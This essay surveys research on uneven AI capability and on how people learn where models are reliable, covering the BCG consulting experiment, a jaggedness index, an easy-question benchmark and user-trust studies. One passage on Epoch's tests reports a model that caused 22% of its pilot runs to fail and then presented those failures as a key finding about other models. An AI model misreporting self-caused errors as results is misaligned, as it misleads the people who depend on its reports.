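The experiment's most obvious limit is that it had only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed it. The 19 points therefore show how much damage one such task can do, but they don't measure how often consultants run into one. The working paper describes how hard it was to find a task that skilled people would consistently do better than the AI. The ratio of 18 questions inside the frontier to one case outside it doesn't measure that frequency either, since the researchers picked both sets.

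Graders also used different criteria for the two assignments, scoring the shoe answers for quality and the brand recommendation as right or wrong. If they had marked the brand memos only for how well they argued, GPT-4 would have looked successful there too. Perhaps some of the shoe plans contained mistakes that would have made a real product fail. The design experts' marks make it less likely that GPT-4 merely fooled graders who knew nothing about shoes, but nobody made the shoes and tried to sell them.

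Each participant did only one assignment, so the experiment shows that similar groups using GPT-4 did well on the shoe assignment and badly on the brand case, not that the same person trusted it correctly on one and wrongly on the other. BCG strongly encouraged the AI groups to use GPT-4, and nearly all of them did. Otherwise, some might have done the brand case by hand. The participants were junior staff at one elite firm, which rewards quality within a deadline more than speed, and the researchers caution that results could differ for senior managers or in jobs that pay people to work fast.

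Participants also used an old model, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and a newer one might find the clue in the interviews straight away. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, but their 2026 version doesn't report re-running the brand case on a newer model. That test would be easy and useful. If the newer model solved the case, it would show that this particular gap had closed, though researchers would still have to look for gaps elsewhere.

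The broader pattern has some outside support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2024 review of many experiments, which found that AI tends to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. But the review can't establish which tasks AI helps with inside a single profession, which is the BCG study's distinctive claim.

BCG also ran a second large experiment. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, explains that the first study used tasks workers could do on their own, while the second used tasks beyond their existing abilities. *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* describes how generalist consultants tried three data-science tasks: writing code to clean data, building a tool to predict sports results for betting, and judging whether statistical results from ChatGPT were meaningful. Those who used AI for the coding task scored 86% of the benchmark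 set by professional data scientists, a 49-point improvement. This is good evidence that AI can extend what people can do, but the experiment didn't test whether they can tell when a familiar task falls outside the frontier.

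## Where current AI systems fail and whether the failures follow fields

The BCG experiment showed that "consulting" is a poor label for what a model can do, but two tasks are too few to show where a model's competence ends. Researchers have since proposed a way to measure unevenness across many tasks, and have tested much newer models on tasks ranging from counting coffee mugs to planning research. The failures they found only partly match the divisions between human fields.

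### Measuring jaggedness

A group at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a list of tasks. For each task they take the average human score, μ, and the standard deviation of human scores, σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. The model's score, x, then becomes a z-score:

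z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the average person, and a negative z-score means it scored below average.

Some z-scores would be useless. If no human can do a task at all, everybody scores zero, σ is zero, and z is infinite. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each score at a limit C, for example 3, which is close to the level of the best person in a thousand:

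z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The clipped scores for all the tasks make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those N scores around their own average, z̄′:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 for a model that beats people by the same margin at everything, and also for a model that is equally bad at everything.

Morris and colleagues give an example that uses two tasks and one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. One task is the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which you work out a rule from a few coloured grids.

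| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |

Neither z-score reaches 3, so clipping changes nothing. Their average is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from it, so J is about 1.50. Two tasks are far too few to judge the model in general, and Morris and colleagues use the figures only to illustrate the method.

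### Why the answer depends on people and on the list

The measure compares the model with people because raw scores depend on the difficulty of the test as well as the model's ability. People are uneven too, and most adults are much better at recognising a friend's face than at multiplying four-digit numbers. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people therefore counts as smooth on this measure.

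That suits the problem of discounting, because people guess what a stranger can do from their experience with other people. Someone who can do contest maths can nearly always count the mugs on a table, so a listener who sees the maths will assume the ability to count.

The z-score is less useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series, scored 75% on the visual puzzles. That gives it a z-score of 0.47, above the average person, but it still got a quarter of the puzzles wrong. The reverse can happen on easy tasks. If people get 99% of some simple questions right, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a model that gets 96% right would have a z-score of −3, the worst possible, while being wrong only one time in 25.

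The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the worked example, the maths baseline comes from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual baseline comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If they were the maths baseline, the model's maths score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.01 without any change in the model.

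The list of tasks matters even more. If a tester replaced the single maths test with nine similar ones, and the model scored 1.99 on all of them, the visual puzzles would be one task in ten and J would fall to 0.90. Morris and colleagues calculate almost the same index (0.91) for Gemini 3 Pro on the original two tasks, so adding similar tests can make a model look smoother by about as much as a new generation did.

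There is no neutral list to fall back on. Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of drawing one up:

- Psychologists' categories of mental ability, such as memory and reasoning, give a manageable list of ten to twenty headings. But doing well on a memory test may not tell you whether a model can do a job, and human categories may miss abilities that people lack.
- Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for users to understand. Official catalogues of them run from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills, though, and any shorter selection is hard to justify.
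- A list based on what people actually use AI for would matter most to policymakers, but it changes as the uses change and always lags behind them.

The index also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak, which is the information an audience most needs. A model with the two scores swapped, poor at maths and excellent at visual puzzles, would have the same J. To decide what to discount, a listener would need the whole profile of scores.

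### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) shows some of the weaknesses of current models. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

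The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as an original question plus three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. This lets the researchers test whether a model can solve a family at least once and whether it solves the family every time.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five solved every family at least once. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across each family, the five averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The model with the widest gap solved almost every family at least once but solved few of them every time.

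Random mistakes could explain much of the best models' drop to 85.8%. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, would get four questions in a row right only about 88.5% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Small error rates add up when every answer must be right, which is a problem for software that carries out long chains of steps without supervision, but much less of one for somebody asking a single question.

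The top models solved every family at least once, so a warning such as "this model can't count objects" would be false. The model usually counts correctly, but it states the occasional wrong count in the same tone as the correct ones, which makes the error hard for the user to spot.

The wrong answers cluster in visual perception, to which Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of them. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

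Part of that cluster comes from the exam's make-up, because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. But if questions with images were no more likely to produce mistakes than the others, visual mistakes would account for at most about 58% of the total. On these figures, questions with images produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as text-only questions.

### An exam made out of failures

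The First Exam's makers chose questions that AI fails on, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI fails on easy questions in ordinary use. They collected mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts, in May or June 2026. A question also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd from such a capable system.

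This is a sensible way to find faults, but a bad way to estimate how common they are. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the distinction from software engineering, where testers look for likely failures when they want to discover faults, but use a representative sample of the software's intended work when they want to assess reliability. The representative sample may turn up fewer new faults, but it is better evidence of how the system will perform for its intended users. Zhao concludes that a claim about reliability should name those users and the conditions of use.

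So the error rate of 2% to 4% among the top models probably overstates how often they fail on simple questions people ordinarily ask. This selection will continue, because Google DeepMind is running a public competition to find more everyday questions that models get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes (payable in merchandise).

Models' greater difficulty with images is harder to attribute to selection, because the text questions had to pass the same filter. Text questions written to catch models out do seem to be getting less effective. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions involving tricks, social situations and moving objects. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its website advertised it as a test on which ordinary people beat every model, but that claim is now crossed out.

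### Taste, judgment and other people's jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

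In that round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a fail, because an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, so the index would not have predicted this gap.

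The 17-point gap is less reliable if the November round was about as small as the October one. With 11 tasks, one complete failure lowers a model's average by nine points. Epoch also set the standard itself, and another employer might care less about the style of a graphic. Still, the tasks are a sample of real work from a workplace, which makes them closer to Zhao's idea of reliability testing than the First Exam is.

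In October, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that involved judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's charts. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

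That second mistake is remarkable because the subject was AI, and the model was presumably trained on plenty of text about it. The model could write the code and run the experiment, but it did not consider that a surprising result might be its own fault. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking them to check themselves is unlikely to fix these problems.

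Models showed a similar weakness in a separate Epoch test of a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new training method that would match one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one human discovery, so the exact percentage is weak evidence about research in general.

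Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks the model is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He thinks the remaining gap is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or made-up facts.

For example, Mollick asked Fable to make something fun out of a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading and an exam that his students called inhumane. Fable's research was excellent, and Mollick found no major errors in it, but the first version was a dreary website that laid out a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without checking what Auden had said about the poem. Mollick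 had to notice each problem before it could be fixed, though each fix took only minutes.

Mollick isn't sure how much of this was a weakness in the model and how much was a difference in taste or a vague request. That doubt is fair, and it also applies to some of Epoch's results. Miscounting mugs is a factual error, but whether a website is joyless is partly a matter of taste, and a stricter teacher might have liked it.

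Mollick claims that simple errors are no longer the issue, but the First Exam, which came out two weeks later, consists almost entirely of them. The two are compatible if simple errors have become uncommon in everyday use and mostly involve looking closely at pictures. Anyone who works mainly with text and code, as Mollick did in these trials, could then go a long time without seeing one.

### Four kinds of boundary

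These failures differ in a way that matters a lot to an audience. You can sort them by taking a question that a model answers correctly and asking what you would have to change to get a wrong answer.

| Boundary | What you change | Example | Could a label mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | The subject, keeping the kind of task the same | A model that leads in maths and trails in software engineering | Yes, and people already know the labels |
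| Skill | The kind of task, keeping the subject the same | Writing the code for an experiment, then judging what its results mean | Sometimes, if users can see which skill a question needs |
| Wording | Only the phrasing, objects or layout | Two members of one First Exam family | No |
| Chance | Nothing; you just ask again | The same question answered correctly, then incorrectly | No, although a tester can state how often it happens |

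People can already handle failures that follow field boundaries. If a model were reliable in chemistry but not in medicine, they could discount its medical claims, much as a sensible listener discounts Pauling's.

Some limits of an AI's skill are easier to recognize than others. Anybody can see whether a question includes a photograph, so "check its answers about images" is an easy rule to follow, and it would cover most of the wrong answers on the First Exam. "Check its answers when the question needs judgment" is much harder to follow, because almost all real work needs some judgment, and you may not know where until you have done the work yourself. GPT-4's mistake in the BCG brand case was of this second kind.

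When an AI system answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, no label can mark the difference in advance, because both versions belong to the same subject and need the same skill. The most a user can do is ask in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

Chance errors have even fewer features that users could recognise, but they are the easiest to reduce. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question in some domain correctly, with errors independent between attempts. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 97.2%. Another model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong has the same average accuracy, but asking it three times doesn't help. A label might help only with the second model's failures, provided that the questions it gets wrong have something recognisable in common.

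The First Exam's headline result doesn't show whether a model failed because one version of a question confused it or because it made a random error. To pass a family of question variations under the paper's strict measure, a model must succeed across the variations and across repeated attempts. Kelly and colleagues built the measure that way because a user suffers from both kinds of failure. Someone deciding whether to rephrase the question, repeat it or give up on the model would need a separate figure for each.

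### How much do subjects differ?

There is decent evidence that models' abilities differ by subject, at least when compared with each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and its 170 in maths was a record. In software engineering, it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

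Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar with different tasks and a newer version of the OpenAI model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they tested models on 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Because two different groups found the same weakness, it is less likely that either result is a fluke.

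These rankings help someone choose a model for a particular job. They help less with discounting a model's advice, because they mostly show which model is better within a subject. The official who trusts a model on theorems and wonders about its housing advice needs to compare its reliability in the two subjects. An index score of 170 doesn't measure that reliability, because it isn't a share of correct answers.

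*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* comes closer to that comparison. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose ideas, such as new experiments or methods, in response to 155 questions in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, nanoscience and environmental science. A model kept adding ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas it had produced by then.

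The strongest models did well in different fields. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience. Condensed matter physics and nanoscience are closely related, so a human physicist with many ideas in one would probably have some in the other.

However, the same models varied greatly from question to question. The better ones produced a very large number of ideas on some questions and very few on others, and much of their higher average came from the questions with many ideas. Mathur and colleagues divide physics into four parts, which brings the total to nine subjects with about 17 questions each. With so few questions, very high counts on one or two could make a model look strong in a whole subject.

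The study has other limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, another AI model judged whether the ideas were coherent and new, and producing many ideas doesn't mean they are good. The results include no human scores, so they show unevenness but can't show jaggedness as Morris and colleagues define it. Human scientists may also find it easier to come up with ideas about neuroscience.

Even a solid difference in performance between subjects might actually be a difference in skills. Maths and coding have many clearly defined problems with checkable answers, while running a research project or advising a city takes much more judgment. If models are simply better at clearly defined tasks, they will seem strong in maths and weak in policy, even though the same model might be excellent at a clearly defined policy question, such as calculating what a rent cap would have cost landlords last year.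 A user who had learned to distrust the model on policy would doubt that answer without good reason.

To tell the two apart, a tester would have to set the same kinds of task in every field. For example, the tester could set a calculation, a close reading of a diagram and a judgment about which finding matters most in each of law, biology and chip design. If the model's scores varied more between fields than between kinds of task, the names of fields would be a useful guide to where it fails.

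That would take many tasks per domain, and GDPx averages about 19. If a model passed three quarters of 19 tasks, its true success rate in that domain could easily be 19 points higher or lower. Its makers also chose domains where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate, so it doesn't cover the official's question about rents.

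## Whether people learn where an AI is reliable

Most users see only a few dozen of a model's answers and have to guess how reliable it is on other questions, while a tester can ask thousands to map its weaknesses. The official who spent a month proving theorems with the model has only those proofs to go on when judging its housing advice. Researchers have run experiments on how people make such guesses and whether practice or training improves them. In many of these experiments, the researchers chose when the AI would be wrong, so the findings depend less on the model's age than benchmark scores do.

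### What people conclude from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Survey participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

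When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their minds at all. So they looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses covering 79 tasks, from school subjects and law to puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their expectations. Given one case where people revised and one where they didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, so people seem to generalise in fairly regular ways. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change what they expected in arithmetic. The average predicted chance of revision was higher after wrong answers (46%) than after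 right ones (32%).

This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people don't automatically extend their trust from one subject to every other. But people who leave an estimate unchanged aren't necessarily being cautious, since it may have been too high to begin with.

People generalise about robots similarly. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) had 32 people watch a household robot fetch objects or navigate a room, or ride in a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw two tasks, either both successes or both failures, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine with other tasks. In the household test, trust in a similar task differed from trust in the observed one by only 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a different kind of task. After a success, trust also carried over more readily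 to easier tasks than to harder ones.

Both habits work well for judging people. People who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones, and somebody who can park between two cars can park in an empty lot. But an AI system with uneven abilities can fail at a task that is similar to, or easier than, one it does well. Soh and colleagues programmed the robot's successes and failures, so their experiment shows how trust spreads between tasks but not whether the robot deserved it.

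### How a better model can give worse results

An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. In real use, people choose which questions to give a model, and they choose partly according to what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues write the performance of a model f in use as:

Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

Here h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model has more 1s, but people may also give it different questions.

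In one thought experiment, two models both get all arithmetic right. The first can't do anything else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic. Users of the second decide it is good at maths and give it all three subjects.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets 100 questions and answers them all correctly, while the second gets 300 and answers 200 correctly. The second model is at least as good at every kind of question, but a third of its answers are wrong. Its users get 100 more correct answers than the first model's users, but also 100 wrong ones, so they are worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

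To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, including GPT-4 and several older or smaller ones, using the score:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

In this formula, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the user's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone willing to use a model when it is more likely right than wrong has an α of 1, and someone who insists on being 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them so that 1 was the maximum. GPT-4 came first when α was 1, with 0.569. When α was 99, it came last, with 0.379, behind even Alpaca, a much smaller model, which scored 0.392.

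That reversal is the paper's best-known result, but it's small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on beliefs about questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that users would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so the models differed very little. Somebody who insisted on 99% also wouldn't have used a model they thought was 60% likely to be right. The beliefs came from BERT's predictions rather than from people using these models. The study gives good reason to think that better models can mislead their users more, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's users got worse results.

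### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study one particular way of generalising, which they call human projection. It means assuming that whatever is difficult for people is difficult for AI. In their model, the difficulty a user expects an AI to have with a task is:

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

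A user with λ = 0 sees which tasks are actually hard for the AI, while a user with λ = 1 sees only which tasks are hard for humans.

They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult. How hard people found a question told the researchers almost nothing about whether ChatGPT would get it right, and it failed about one question in five at every level of difficulty. (Current models are far better at maths, so the 82% is only of historical interest.)

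Then 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do, with small payments for accuracy. They expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy questions and too pessimistic for the hard ones. Another 222 people predicted how a random human would do, and their predictions dropped about twice as steeply between easy and hard questions. People therefore seem to expect AI to do worse on harder questions, as humans do, but less sharply. Part of the difference may come from believing that machines are better at maths overall.

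Participants also saw ChatGPT's result on one more question. A failure lowered their expectations more when the question was easy, and a success raised them more when it was hard. That would be sensible with a human test-taker, since a person who can't do fourth-grade sums will probably struggle with high school algebra, but it was a mistake with this version of ChatGPT, because its results on easy and hard questions did little to predict each other.

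### Sixty chances to learn

People might drop this assumption with practice. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 maths problems, one at a time, each with a blue or green border. For each problem, they picked either a random human or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their pick had solved it. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

| | Blue (easier for people) | Green (harder for people) |
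|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | 78% | 23% |
| AI success rate | 66% | 66% |

The best policy was to use humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones. About half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. The shares that chose the best policy were 55% and 73%, respectively.

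The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and the AI's weakness on blue problems was hard to spot. A participant who split the 30 blue problems evenly between humans and the AI would, by chance, have seen the AI do at least as well as the humans nearly 30% of the time. Over-using the AI also made little difference to the score, since using it for all of the last 20 problems would get about 13 right instead of 14. The odds and the stakes were the same for both groups, so neither explains why one over-used the AI more than the other. The black box group started with lower expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-use remained when the researchers adjusted for that.

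An earlier sample of 309 people did the same experiment without being told that blue meant grade school level and green meant high school level. They saw only the colours and some example problems. The black box again reduced over-use, but it didn't increase the share of people who found the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which colour was harder for people. It seems that removing the human name helped people find the best policy only when they also knew what the colours meant.

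Under their theory, someone who projects completely sums up the AI in a single level of ability, concludes that it is either better or worse than humans, and uses it for everything or nothing. Such a person would never settle on using the AI for one colour only, yet more than half of the Morgan group found the right split. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary people can learn selective reliance, using an AI's answers on some tasks and not on others. Participants faced two kinds of task, each marked by its own colour, and saw the result of every choice on the next screen.

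### Do strange mistakes put people off?

If people expect AI to fail in human ways, a very inhuman failure could drive them away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it is useless to answer with where in the car to install the seat or with the best brand of baby food, but the first mistake is understandable and the second is bizarre.

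The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents real failures that were either understandable or bizarre, matched so that other parents had rated both types equally useless. Of those who saw understandable failures, 49% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Few people went on to use Dewey, but more did so after seeing understandable failures (3.3%) than bizarre ones (1.3%). Dewey is mostly accurate, so people who turned away because of a bizarre answer probably missed something useful.

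In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find a similar effect but mostly didn't. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning $0.50 for each success.

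The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People responded rather weakly to the number of errors. When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, a relative drop of 44%, bids fell by 22%. Some of this weak response is reasonable, because ten diagrams is a small sample and participants may have had prior experience with other AI tools.

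Bids hardly differed between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones, but the easy errors lowered people's opinion of how useful AI is by more. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid clearly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The researchers found that subgroup by exploring the data afterwards, so the result needs testing in a new study.

To explain why easy errors made so little difference, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between alignment and clarity. A boundary is aligned if it falls where the user already expected it. It is clear if the user is confident about where it falls, expected or not. Their example is a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. That is nothing like a person, but nobody is surprised, and people rely on calculators without hesitation. Alignment helps people reach clarity from fewer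 examples, but they can also reach it without alignment if they have enough experience or the pattern is obvious enough.

In the diagram experiment, failing on the simple diagrams was about as easy to notice as failing on the complex ones. If what matters is how easy failures are to notice, the two groups should have bid similar amounts, and they did. Dewey's failures had no pattern that parents could have used to predict the next one, which may be why strangeness mattered more in that experiment. This reading is plausible, but the two experiments were very different. Anthis and colleagues propose testing it directly by tying errors to features that are harder to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

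The main comparisons also use each group's average bid over all the new diagrams. These averages show how much people relied on the tool overall, but not whether they relied on it in the right places, which is important for discounting. A participant who had learned exactly where the tool was reliable would bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones, or the reverse, and could have the same average as someone who had learned nothing.

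### Simple rules and noisy ones

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured whether people learn where an AI is reliable. They built a game in which assembly-line workers decide whether objects are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was simulated, so the researchers could choose when it failed, for example on every small circle.

In each round a worker either accepted Marvin's advice or pressed a button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Because the researchers had assigned defects at random, workers couldn't learn to spot them and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

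Workers got better with practice when Marvin's failures followed a simple rule. One worker first decided that Marvin failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the failures followed two rules joined by "or", such as red squares or small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, since that left more possible rules to consider.

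Bansal and colleagues then made the boundary noisy. The table shows Marvin's error rates in each version. It also shows the average earnings from accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule, calculated from the payments.

| Marvin's error rate outside the rule | Marvin's error rate inside the rule | Average gain from accepting outside the rule | Did workers' choices improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
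| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | Barely, with about half choosing correctly |

Workers coped when Marvin was sometimes right in the region where it made errors, as long as it was always right elsewhere. They hardly improved when it could make errors in both regions.

The last version was a rather harsh test. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earned only a cent on average, and about one time in seven it cost 16 cents, so a worker who gave up on Marvin lost little. With lower penalties for mistakes, more people might have found the boundary. The experiment also used just 25 workers per version. It dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

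Real language models are more like the last row than the first. Even the best models sometimes get easy questions wrong, and their errors are rarely confined to one category. Real tasks also have far more features than a coloured shape.

### Learning without an answer key

Marvin's workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without that feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

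When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful model and 48% for the unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive without feedback, so participants learned nothing about the unhelpful model from four conversations in which it was wrong every time. Its higher figure doesn't mean that people prefer bad advice.

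The questions were deliberately difficult. In a trial run, people got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants had little knowledge to check the model against. People who know a subject well would presumably do better, but they also need the advice least.

Participants relied heavily on the model from the start. Their trust changed mostly by falling when they saw that the model was wrong, rather than by slowly growing when it was good. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

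Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the model was overall, not where it was accurate. But if people can't recognise an adviser that is always wrong, it's hard to see how they could learn where a usually correct one goes wrong. Some work provides plenty of feedback on whether a model was right. A programmer, for example, can run the code and see it crash. But an official who takes a model's advice on a rent cap may wait years for the result, and even then won't know what would have happened without the cap.

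### Can somebody teach the boundary instead?

If users can't work out where a model is reliable, someone who has tested it could tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users "behavior descriptions", or details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A blunter option is to give users short rules, such as "do not use the model for linear equations".

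Rules like this have a mixed record. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to discover a model's failures automatically and teach them to users. The lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which step had gone wrong.

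They judge a possible rule by its coverage and its error ratio:

coverage = (errors the rule describes) / (all the model's errors)

error ratio = (wrong answers in the group) / (right answers in the group)

A rule with low coverage isn't worth remembering, and people who follow one with a low error ratio will avoid a model that is usually right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three.

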